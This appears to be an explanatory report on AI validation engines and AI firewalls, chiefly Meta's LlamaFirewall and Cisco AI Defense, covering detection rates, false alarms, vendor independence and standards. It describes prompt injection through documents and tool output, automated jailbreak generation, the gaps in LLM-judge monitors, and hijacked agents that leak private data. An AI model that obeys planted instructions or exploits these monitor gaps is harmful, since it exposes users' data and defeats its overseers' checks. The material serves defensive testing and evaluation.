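# AI validation engines and AI firewalls: how they work, how they are tested, and what independent validators can verify

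## What AI validation engines and AI firewalls do

An AI validation engine is software that runs many automated tests, most of them adversarial, against an AI model or an application built on one, and reports the failures. An AI firewall is software that sits between a model and its users, data sources and tools, inspects the model's inputs and outputs, and can block, edit or log them. Vendors also sell AI firewalls as "guardrails" or "runtime protection". Some vendors, including Cisco, sell the engine and the firewall together.

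AI validation engines and AI firewalls are in demand because large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, cannot reliably distinguish which parts of their input carry authority. A model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents the application has fetched as a single stream of text. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats some of that text as instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in a document or web page. A jailbreak is a related attack, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

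A bank's customer-service chatbot might answer questions about accounts and fees, look up passages in the bank's internal documents, and use a few tools, such as one that sends email and one that opens a complaint. Customers interact with the deployed system, which includes the model, its system prompt, filters, retrieved documents and tools, so the bank has to test the whole system rather than the model alone.

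Before release, the bank's staff run a validation engine against the chatbot. The engine sends thousands of prompts, including attempts to extract another customer's data or make the chatbot ignore its instructions, and scores each reply. Some scores come from a fixed check, such as whether a dummy account number appears in the reply. For others, a second language model grades the reply against a marking scheme. The bank gets a list of failures by type. Validation engines automate much of red teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The bank repeats the tests after every change, because a new model version, an edited system prompt or a newly indexed folder of documents can bring back a fault that an earlier release had fixed.

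Meta built one set of tests of this kind, described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It started with harmless tasks for an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, in a simulated phone with calendar, messaging and email. It then planted malicious instructions in the text that the tools return. This gave 600 scenarios, half of them harmless, with seven injection techniques and eight categories of threat. The harmless half is necessary because a defence that blocked everything would otherwise get full marks.

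Meta released its AI firewall, LlamaFirewall, as open source in April 2025 and says it uses the firewall in production. Testing also helped build the firewall's main detector, PromptGuard 2, which Meta trained partly on attacks from red teaming earlier versions.

### One request through the firewall

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot to explain a fee on last month's statement and to email the fee policy. The firewall inspects the message before it reaches the model. It looks for direct injections and jailbreaks, card numbers or other personal data that should not enter the system, and prompts so long that they waste computing time.

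The application then searches the bank's documents and picks out a few passages. The firewall checks whether this customer may see them and whether any contain planted instructions. Anyone who can edit an internal page, or send the bank a file that ends up in the index, could have planted those instructions. A check on user input alone would miss them because they aren't in what the customer typed.

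Next the model receives the system prompt, the conversation and the passages, and drafts a reply. The firewall checks the draft for other people's data, fragments of the system prompt, and abusive or dangerous content. The model also proposes a tool call, in this case to send an email. A tool call is also output, but it has effects outside the conversation, so the firewall has to compare the recipient and content with what the customer wanted before the email is sent. Whatever the tool returns goes back to the model as new input, so the firewall needs to scan that too.

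LlamaFirewall divides this work among several scanners. PromptGuard 2 screens text from users and tools, while AlignmentCheck monitors the agent's reasoning and actions. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a web page containing a hidden injection. The firewall drops the page if PromptGuard 2 flags it. If PromptGuard 2 misses the injection and the agent starts to summarise the user's private chats instead of planning the trip, AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the run before any data is sent out.

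Banks already operate web application firewalls, which filter the traffic that reaches a website. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test plan for AI firewalls, compares the two kinds of firewall. A web application firewall examines HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a server, and matches their headers, parameters and contents against rules and signatures. A customer's message to the chatbot passes because it is a well-formed request. The AI firewall examines the message's wording, together with the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the proposed tool calls, and its verdicts are mostly probabilistic. Those verdicts can depend on context. For example, a line telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions is suspicious in an uploaded invoice but normal in the bank's staff training on fraud. SecureIQLab's contrast is slightly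 oversimplified, since AI firewalls also use fixed rules. The bank needs both kinds because an AI firewall does not protect the underlying web server.

### Three ways of deciding

Two rates describe how well a check performs. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the check catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or outputs that it flags.

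The simplest check is a list of fixed patterns. A regular expression, a compact formula for a string of characters, can find anything shaped like a card number, and a checksum can confirm that the digits form a valid one. These rules are fast and easy to explain to an auditor. LlamaFirewall lets developers add their own patterns, and its CodeShield scanner applies patterns and static analysis to code that a model has written. In Meta's production systems, CodeShield's lighter first pass takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for roughly 90% of cases. On a hand-labelled set of code samples, 96% of its flags were correct and it caught 79% of the insecure code.

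Attacks in ordinary language have no fixed shape. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared injection detectors, including a baseline that matched keywords and patterns. The baseline caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set and flagged 22.9% of a separate set of harmless prompts, chosen because they discuss security or look like attacks.

A small trained classifier handles variation better. PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the models they protect. It returns a score between 0 and 1. In Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the firewall blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless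 text.

Meta reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the larger version catches 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a check takes 92.4 milliseconds with the larger version and 19.3 with the smaller. Meta's results for the first PromptGuard show that a classifier with a high summary score can still miss most attacks when its false positive rate is kept low. The first PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.987, which means that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, but it caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

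Meta produced these figures for its own product on a private benchmark, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. The definition of an attack is also narrow. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the classifier labels a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Tests with a wider range of attacks have produced much lower figures. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that PromptGuard 2 detected 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, with 0.4% false positives. Shire and Kim got 36.9% on their main test set. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports that two Prompt Guard variants at their default thresholds missed more than 90% of the attacks in a mixture of test sets, and that no method tested caught more than 12.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

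Much of this gap probably comes from the definition, because a planted request to forward a file does not have to override anything explicitly. Some of it comes from the data. Fomin trained separate detectors and found that their AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test examples came from a dataset not used in training. The bank's documents and customers are in effect another unseen dataset, so the bank will not know its detection rate until somebody measures it on them.

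The remaining method is to use a large language model as judge. After each step that an agent takes, AlignmentCheck gives the judge the user's original request, the record of steps so far and the latest action, and the judge returns a verdict on whether the action serves the request. Meta instructs the judge to let doubtful actions pass, which sets a threshold in words instead of a number. On an in-house test set of hijacked agents, Meta measured a detection rate above 80% and fewer than 4% false positives with capable models. Smaller models raised many more false alarms. The method is slow. Two checks in a log that Meta published took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. An attacker can also try to inject instructions into the judge, so Meta keeps raw tool output away from it.

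Results depend heavily on how the operator words the judge's instructions. Fomin tried four wordings with one small model. The detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording that caught the most injections also flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails.

Operators can combine the methods and run the ones that need little compute first. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured the effect by replaying recorded runs of ten language models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks with planted injections. They counted a successful attack as stopped if a scanner flagged it at any point.

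| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Meta calls the loss in completed tasks modest, but it is about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished, and a bank might not consider that modest. The recordings contain only one style of attack. They also cannot include an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Meta lists adaptive attacks among the limitations of PromptGuard 2.

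### Risks within reach and out of reach

Vendors offer engines and firewalls mainly against the following risks, given here as they would arise at the bank:

- prompt injection, such as a planted line in a supplier's file that redirects the chatbot
- data leakage, when a reply contains another customer's details or confidential bank documents
- harmful output, from abuse to dangerous advice
- unsafe tool use, for example an email or a complaint that the customer never wanted
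- runaway cost, when someone floods the chatbot with requests or sends enormous prompts

SecureIQLab's test plan covers all of these and takes its categories from a risk list by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Some of the risks can be reduced without clever detection. Request quotas and length limits are the main defence against runaway cost, and strict permissions on tools limit the damage from an injection that gets past every filter.

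Other faults are largely outside what the products do. If the bank has given the chatbot the wrong job, such as steering customers in debt towards more credit, each exchange can be polite, accurate and free of leaks, and the firewall would pass them all. The fault is in the bank's business decision, which somebody has to question directly.

Bias is also hard to catch because it may not show in any single reply. The chatbot might offer fee refunds less readily to customers who write in imperfect English, a pattern that appears only when someone compares outcomes over thousands of customers. The detectors that Shire and Kim describe handle each input separately and keep no memory between requests, so they can't make this comparison. A validation engine can do somewhat better by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or in the quality of the English. However, these pairs test only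 the differences the tester thought of, and they don't cover what staff later do with the chatbot's answers.

Training can also produce a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Meta lists "agent misalignment" among the risks that LlamaFirewall addresses, and AlignmentCheck could flag an action that plainly departs from the user's request. But the published tests introduce the wrong goal through an injection, so they do not measure how well AlignmentCheck detects a model that acquired a wrong goal in training, particularly one whose stated reasoning looks innocent.

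### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detection rate of 97.5% with 1% false positives sounds as though nearly every alert would be a real attack. Whether that is so depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that the bank's chatbot receives one million prompts and that one in a thousand is malicious, so that there are 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. Then:

- true alerts: 1,000 × 0.975 = 975
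- false alerts: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- share of alerts that are real: 975 / (975 + 9,990) ≈ 8.9%

About ten in every eleven alerts concern an innocent customer. In general, with detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of prompts that are attacks, the share of alerts that are real (the precision) is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same firewall looks excellent or nearly useless depending on *p*:

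| Attacks among prompts | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97,500 | 9,000 | 91.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,750 | 9,900 | 49.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 975 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 98 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

Test sets tend to resemble the top row or contain even more attacks. Attacks made up 88.2% of the mixture in *From Detection to Decision*. Live traffic at a bank is presumably much closer to the bottom row.

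Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. In the bank's case, a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.9% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem for AI agents, where one detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879 has a precision of 0.4% when one case in a thousand is an attack. The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless cases, because three of the detectors in that comparison flagged difficult harmless cases more often than other harmless ones. A bank whose customers regularly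 ask about fraud and account security should therefore expect more false alarms than a general benchmark suggests.

Repeated scanning makes false alarms more likely. PromptGuard 2 handles at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of 20 segments would trigger at least one 18% of the time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore treats performance at a low false positive rate as the measure that matters for a firewall that screens every tool output. The paper acknowledges that its own results at a 1% false positive rate make the detectors look better than they would in use, because it chose the threshold on the same harmless examples it used for scoring, while an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

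The harm from these false alarms depends on what the bank does with an alert. If the firewall blocks automatically, 9,990 harmless prompts go unanswered. Jacob and colleagues, in *PromptShield* (2025), doubted that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, and 1% may also be too much for a service that people need. If the firewall only logs alerts, staff have almost 11,000 to read. A workable compromise is to block only the prompts with the highest scores and let the chatbot answer doubtful ones with its tools switched off.

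The 25 attacks that get through also matter because a persistent attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of getting through, 40 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that.

### Tests, audits, certificates and independence

Brochures for these products use the words "tested", "audited" and "certified", which refer to different work. In a test, someone sends defined inputs to a defined version of the system and records what happens. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria. An auditor at the bank would ask whether the engine ran after the last model update, who dealt with the failures and whether the tested configuration was the one that customers use. The auditor may never send the chatbot a prompt. Certification is a formal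 statement, usually by an accredited body, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It is based on a conformity assessment, the formal check against those requirements, and covers only what the certificate names, so a certificate for how the bank manages AI risk does not establish its firewall's detection rate.

A validator is the person or body that tests a system and reports what the tests show. A third-party validator is neither the company that made the product nor the one that uses it. An independent validator has no stake in the result. A firewall vendor that tests the bank's chatbot is a third party, but it isn't independent, because every failure it finds gives the bank a reason to buy its firewall.

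The tests of PromptGuard 2 vary in how independent they are. Meta's figures come from the company that developed the model. Fomin is outside Meta but works at Zenity, a security vendor, and the same paper proposes a rival detection method that does better than PromptGuard 2 on most types of attack. The results are still worth considering, and Fomin has published the code so that others can check them. Shire and Kim, who work at a university in Seoul and compared detectors from several developers, are closer to independent, although they also trained some of the detectors and designed the benchmark.

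Commercial testing laboratories routinely call themselves independent. NSS Labs (2026), for example, describes itself as the leading authority in independent validation of security products in its announcement of two white papers on AI security. It developed one of them, a list of questions for buyers choosing a vendor, with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell to those buyers. A bank relying on such a laboratory should therefore find out who paid for the test, who configured the product and whether the vendor could have stopped publication. The vendors' involvement does not show that any test result is wrong, and it may well have made the questions more practical.

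## Cisco AI Defense: testing and filtering in one product

Robust Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2019, sold a validation engine together with what it called the first AI firewall. Cisco, already an investor, bought the start-up in September 2024. In January 2025 Cisco announced AI Defense, which also combines a validation engine with a firewall, and planned to release it that March.

The start-up's technology became the core of the testing side. In TechTarget's *Cisco AI cybersecurity launch touts shadow AI defense*, Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, credited Robust Intelligence with the engine's method of attack. Cisco built the rest of the product itself in about nine months, according to Techzine's *Cisco AI Defense enables secure deployment of AI*. Cisco's own advantage is that much of its customers' traffic already passes through its equipment, so it can inspect that traffic without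 waiting for each developer to install a filter.

### A validation run

Suppose the bank buys AI Defense to test its chatbot. Staff first choose a target. Cisco's *Validate AI Models and Applications*, a user guide page from July 2025, lists three kinds: a model that AI Defense has found in the bank's cloud account (at that time only on Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models), an application that staff have registered by hand, and an external model at any web address. The external option covers models that the bank reaches through another company's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Staff enter the address and credentials, a request template with a gap where the engine inserts each attack, and the location of the model's text in the response. This is black-box access, which means the tester can only send inputs and read outputs.

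Cisco notes that the "application" option tests the model connected to the application, not the application itself. For the bank, the test leaves out the document search and the tools, where an indirect injection enters and does its damage.

If the bank has downloaded a model instead of renting one, it can also scan the model's files, which can contain code that runs when somebody loads them. Cisco says on its product page that a company can start a scan with an API call whenever a new model enters its registry. A bank that rents its model has no file to scan and has to rely on the provider. According to Cisco's data sheet of May 2026, only the fullest of three licences includes file scanning. Of the other two, one covers testing and the other covers filtering, so a customer can buy either the engine or the firewall alone.

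Next, the engine attacks the model. Cisco advertises more than 200 attack techniques and threat categories. The data sheet lists 45 or more prompt injection techniques, 30 privacy categories, 20 security targets and 50 safety categories, which add up to about 145. *Security for AI*, DJ Sampath's launch slides, also lists some 60 supply-chain vulnerabilities, bringing the total to just over 200. A file scan would presumably look for most of those 60, so the engine probably attacks a rented model in closer to 145 ways.

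Robust Intelligence's attack method, "tree of attacks with pruning", automatically generates several versions of a forbidden request, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest until one works or the attempts run out. Patel said at launch that most companies need seven to ten weeks to validate a model and that Cisco could do it in 30 seconds. In later material, Cisco put the time at minutes. Early in 2026, according to Cisco's *Security for the Agentic Era*, the company added multi-message attacks that adapt to the model's replies. By the middle of the year, customers could also describe their own goal for the engine to pursue.

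The engine then judges whether each attack succeeded. In the 2025 guide, the score is the percentage of attacks that the model blocked, so 100% is perfect. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes how scanners of this kind add up an automated evaluator's verdicts into an attack success rate. The paper is about how unstable these evaluators are, which means that a score depends on the evaluator as well as the model. Customers need a way to challenge a verdict. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a competing engine that lets customers correct individual verdicts and recalculate the score, while keeping the original verdicts on record.

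Scores from different engines are not interchangeable either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer are based on attack success rates that are not meaningfully comparable. If Cisco's engine gave the bank's model a score of 74% and another vendor's engine gave a rival model 80%, the bank could not tell from those scores which model was safer.

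The report classifies the failures and maps them to outside frameworks, including OWASP's risk list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Cisco added its own classification in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) because, it says, each existing framework covers only part of the field. The bank can use the mapping to see which kinds of fault were tested for, but not how thorough the tests were.

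Finally, the bank gets recommendations for firewall rules. Cisco says on its product page that validation automatically generates guardrails for each model's specific vulnerabilities, but in the user guide, Cisco's *Validation* describes a report that "helps to inform and refine" the customer's policies. If the guide is more accurate, someone at the bank still has to read the report and decide what to block.

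### The firewall in use

A rule applies only if the chatbot's traffic passes through the firewall. Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide* lists three ways to route it there. The bank can send its requests through Cisco's gateway, let Multicloud Defense (Cisco's cloud network firewall) intercept the traffic, or have its developers call an inspection API from the chatbot's code. Network interception covers an application even if its developers never thought about security. The API lets developers check traffic at an exact point, such as just after the document search, but it covers only the points where they have added a call. Customers who cannot let prompts leave their premises can run the inspection in their own cloud or data centre, and Cisco says it then receives only management data.

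TrueFoundry's *Cisco AI Defense*, a guide to using Cisco's firewall with TrueFoundry's gateway, lists built-in rules for prompt injection, program code, personal, medical and payment card data, and several kinds of abusive, sexual or violent content. An administrator chooses the rules, adjusts the thresholds and decides what happens when the check fails. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* describes how to connect the firewall to NVIDIA's own guardrail software, which by default blocks content if AI Defense does not respond properly. Letting the content through instead keeps the chatbot running during an outage, but exposes any fault the firewall was covering.

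Cisco introduced Policy Studio in mid-2026 for needs that the built-in rules do not meet. The administrator describes a threat in ordinary language, and an AI agent asks questions to settle what the rule should cover. In Cisco's example, a financial institution does not want its assistant to recommend shares, but the engine gets it to give trading advice within two turns. The administrator asks for a rule against this, and Policy Studio raises related cases such as hypothetical questions, market analysis and general financial guidance. Raising these cases is useful because a rule that blocked any mention of shares would make the assistant useless to many customers.

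Most of the other additions in 2026 concern agents. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which an MCP server offers tools that an agent can call. AI Defense now keeps an inventory of MCP servers, scans them for malicious or unsafe tools, and inspects the requests and responses that pass between agent and server. Cisco's solution overview of September 2026 gives the example of a tool that is supposed to write emails for the user but secretly copies each one to an outsider. A tool can also become unsafe after approval, so AI Defense can rescan registered servers on a schedule. Administrators can list permitted and forbidden tools. Cisco warned in its early-2026 announcement that many of the features it described were still in development, so buyers should check which of these functions they can already use.

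### Find, filter, retest

Cisco argues for combining the two products because the engine can find a fault, the firewall can get a rule against it, and the engine can then test again. Sampath's slides give an example in which a custom model first passes 153 of 208 tests (74%). After someone clicks a button to apply the recommended guardrails, the model passes all 208.

The result depends first on whether the 208 tests covered the faults that matter to the customer. A percentage counts every test equally, though a reply that reveals another customer's account details is much worse for a bank than one with a swear word. General attack categories also cannot cover faults unique to the bank's set-up, such as a document index that ignores access permissions. Custom goals help with this if someone at the bank thinks of the right goal.

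Single-prompt tests also miss many vulnerabilities. Cisco reports that all 15 frontier models it studied were vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, and that success rates for these attacks had no consistent relationship to results on single-message tests. The bank can therefore learn little from a good single-prompt score about how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

Cisco launched Agent Validation, a separate kind of test, in the summer of 2026 because, it said, an agent can do damage through a tool call even when the full transcript looks harmless. The software explores the agent's tools, plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and looks for changes that outlast the session. It confirms a finding only when the agent's reply, the test software's own observations and a separate stream of monitoring data agree. Its report lists which tools it attacked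 and which it skipped. Cisco says the results do not certify or guarantee that an agent is safe.

It is harder to tell whether a new rule covers the fault or only the examples that revealed it. The second run in the slides appears to repeat the first run's 208 tests, and the guardrails were a response to the failures in that first run, so the clean result is weak evidence about attacks outside the set. A clean result would be more informative if the tests were a fresh random sample of the attacks that the model will face. With a true failure rate of *q*, the chance of passing all of them would then be (1 − *q*)^208, which drops below 5% once *q* exceeds about 1.4%. The slides also don't show how many harmless prompts were blocked, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking too much.

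The software might add a general prompt injection detector, which should help beyond the 55 failures, or a pattern written for those prompts, which may miss a paraphrase. Cisco's engineers describe both approaches in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They write text patterns, called signatures, for quick protection against a newly discovered attack, and retrain their detection models later. They acknowledge that detection models often do badly on attacks unlike those in their training data, and that to their knowledge every current detection system can be bypassed under some conditions.

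Swanda and colleagues also say that their red teaming uses the software that generates attacks for training their detectors. This is efficient, but it makes a successful retest weaker evidence that the firewall works, because the firewall may have been trained on the same kinds of attack that the engine then sends. A bank can get a more reliable result by holding back some of the failures when it sets the rules, then testing with those failures, attacks from another supplier, and a large sample of ordinary customer messages.

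The retest also has to go through the firewall. If the bank's firewall check is in the chatbot's code and the engine sends its prompts directly to the model, the second run will test the unprotected model again. The bank would have to point the engine at the chatbot's own address or at the gateway.

Retesting after a model update is mostly up to the customer. In its launch slides, Cisco promises continuous validation, triggered by changes to the model and by new threats. Customers can automate a run, since Cisco's *Start AI Validation* documents an API call for it, but the procedure in the 2025 guide begins with a person clicking a button. If the bank rents a model and the provider changes it without notice, nothing in the bank's own release process would start a new test, so the bank also needs to run tests on a schedule. Cisco's own findings are a reason to be strict about retesting. The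 company says its research found that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, made models three times as susceptible to jailbreaks and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. Cisco's documentation and announcements don't indicate how many customers retest.

The firewall changes too. Swanda and colleagues explain that Cisco releases each new version alongside the old one, at first in "shadow" mode, where it records verdicts without affecting customers. Cisco then moves customers over gradually. This protects against a sudden wave of false alarms, but the bank's last test covered only the old version. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, recommends keeping attacks that once succeeded and rerunning them after every change to a prompt or tool. It also warns that a clean run is evidence, not proof, because it covers only the attacks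 tried and depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Published accuracy

At the launch, Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked what the product's false positives and false negatives were, and told TechTarget that Cisco would "have to prove that this thing actually works". The paper by Swanda and colleagues, published eight months later, describes how Cisco weighs changes in the detection rate and the false positive rate before each release. Cisco therefore evidently measures both, but the paper gives no values for either.

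*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) gives figures for the firewall. Sendín compared four products for ML6, a Belgian company that builds AI applications. He used about 80,000 prompts in Dutch, 37% of them harmful, and left the products at or near their default settings. The last column below, which is not from Sendín, applies the precision formula from the previous section to his results, for traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

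| Firewall | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Cisco had the best balance in the test, and it keeps its lead when attacks are rare. Its firewall still missed about one attack in six and flagged one harmless prompt in eleven. On the bank's million prompts, it would raise 843 true alerts and nearly 89,000 false ones. Sendín deliberately included ambiguous messages, so a bank whose customers write more clearly might see fewer errors. Even so, few banks could let a firewall with a similar error rate block customers automatically.

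Cisco published its own figures in a blog post soon afterwards. It tested the firewall on nearly 6,000 conversations in each of nine languages, about 14% of them adversarial. The false positive rate ranged from 2.3% to 5.8%. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.796 in Arabic to 0.860 in Portuguese. Cisco labelled the conversations using its own threat classification, so the test measures how well the firewall applies Cisco's definitions. A customer who defines an attack differently could get different results.

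Cisco also claims in the post that the false positive rate would be much lower in live use, where most traffic is harmless. But a larger share of harmless traffic would not lower the rate, because it is measured only on harmless conversations. It would fall only if customers' harmless messages were easier to recognise than those in the test, and most of Cisco's test data already came from public collections of ordinary chatbot conversations. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, would get worse in live use. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack and the false positive rate were 2.3%, only about 4% of alerts would be real even if the firewall caught every attack.

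In the same post Cisco calls the ML6 benchmark "independent". The benchmark came out on 22 June. On 14 April, ML6 (2026) had announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Cisco and joined the design partner programme for AI Defense, in which it helps develop the product. ML6 also promotes AI Defense to its customers on a partner page. The author note in Sendín's article lists Cisco among his industry collaborations, but the article does not mention the partnership. ML6 is a third party, but it has a stake in the result. None of this shows that Sendín's numbers are wrong, and he reports Cisco's misses and false alarms openly. Still, a buyer would want someone without such ties to repeat the comparison.

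Both sets of figures concern the firewall. Cisco does not seem to have published comparable figures for the validation engine, such as the share of known faults it finds or how often its verdicts agree with human reviewers. Mehta's question is therefore still open for the validation engine, which Cisco presented as the product's main novelty.

### Selling both the test and the remedy

A firewall vendor benefits from finding failures until the customer buys the firewall, and then benefits when the next test goes well. Cisco chooses the attacks, judges the replies, recommends the rules and then measures whether they worked. This can distort the outcome even if nobody cheats, because the report recommends what the vendor sells. Suppose the engine finds that the bank's chatbot can be made to send emails to strangers. The best remedy may be to restrict the email tool to the customer's registered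 address, which costs almost nothing, but the bank may not think of that if the report leads straight to a button for applying guardrails.

This arrangement is common in the industry. Palo Alto Networks' engine also produces a report with recommended security settings for the attacked system, including a runtime security profile.

Cisco's best argument for combining testing and filtering in one product is speed. Cisco gives the example of an attack technique that researchers published on 9 April. By 12 April the company had added examples of the attack to its engine and detection logic to its firewall, and on 26 April it used the attack successfully while testing a customer's models. A separate testing company would have had to report the fault to the customer, who would have had to explain it to the firewall vendor and wait for an update. Sampath made a similar argument to TechTarget at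 the launch, saying that customers can "patch the model" with guardrails much more efficiently than they can retrain it.

This is convincing for a known attack, because many attackers will try it in the weeks after publication. But Cisco's threat researchers supply both the engine and the firewall, so an attack they have not noticed, or have ranked as unlikely, will be missing from both. The retest will then find no problem, even though the firewall cannot detect the attack.

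The bank could reduce the conflict and keep most of the speed by using Cisco's engine for daily work and quick fixes, and periodically having someone with no stake in selling a firewall attack the whole chatbot. Because Cisco licenses the engine and firewall separately, the bank could also pair one vendor's engine with another's firewall. Patel told Techzine that AI Defense works alongside other companies' security products, although the same article describes it as another reason for customers to drop those products.

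## OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and ISO: what alignment with a standard shows

A bank comparing Cisco's AI Defense with a rival product will probably find that both vendors cite published frameworks. Cisco advertises that AI Defense "makes it easy to comply with AI security standards" and gives the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications as an example. But the Top 10 is a list of risks, with no requirements that a product could meet or fail.

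Vendors cite several kinds of document, and the kind determines what the bank can learn from the claim.

| Kind of document | Contents | What a bank can learn from a vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Names and descriptions of faults or attacks | Which faults the vendor says it considered |
| Process standard | Work that an organisation should do | How the vendor, or its customer, organises that work |
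| Product test | Fixed inputs, conditions and scoring, sometimes with a pass mark | How one version of the product performed |

"Aligned" has no fixed meaning in any of these cases, and nobody has to check the claim before a vendor prints it.

### Lists of risks and attacks

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 in August, with contributions from hundreds of security specialists. Each entry describes a risk, attack scenarios and ways to reduce the risk. Prompt injection is first (LLM01), followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs.

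*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti, explains that the ranking is based three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. On the incident record alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which developers work so hard to prevent injections that few clean cases reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if companies rarely reported injections against their own chatbots. Either way, the ranking is not evidence that any product works.

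Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the largest gap between the two rankings for any risk. A firewall built to detect prompt injection (LLM01) would let through a confident wrong answer about a bank fee, so a bank with good LLM01 coverage may still be exposed to a more common fault.

The numbering also changes between editions, so a vendor that cites an entry by number without the year has not identified the risk. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in 2025 but is misinformation in 2026, and the leakage entry is now LLM08, with a wider scope.

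Security vendors help pay for this work. In September, OWASP (2026) announced F5 and WitnessAI as new sponsors, and Palo Alto Networks said in the same announcement that it contributes to the list. A vendor that cites the list may therefore be citing something it helped to write or fund.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies and mitigations. Prompt injection is one technique, with direct and indirect variants. Security teams use ATLAS to describe attacks in the same terms and to find kinds of attack they have not considered. When a validation engine maps its tests to ATLAS, it can fill a technique's entry with a single test prompt. MITRE lists guardrails among the mitigations but gives no figure for how well they must work.

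### Process guidance and management systems

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the AI Risk Management Framework calls for a method of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Each organisation chooses its own tests, and the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

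In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, including red teaming to test how well a system resists prompt injection. A bank that tried ten attacks in one afternoon and a bank that tried 10,000 after every update could both say they had followed that suggestion.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. An outside body can therefore audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate. One control is to define how the organisation will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. If a firewall vendor set a target of catching 60% of injections, justified it in its risk assessment and documented that it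 met it, an auditor would have no basis in ISO/IEC 42001 for demanding 90%.

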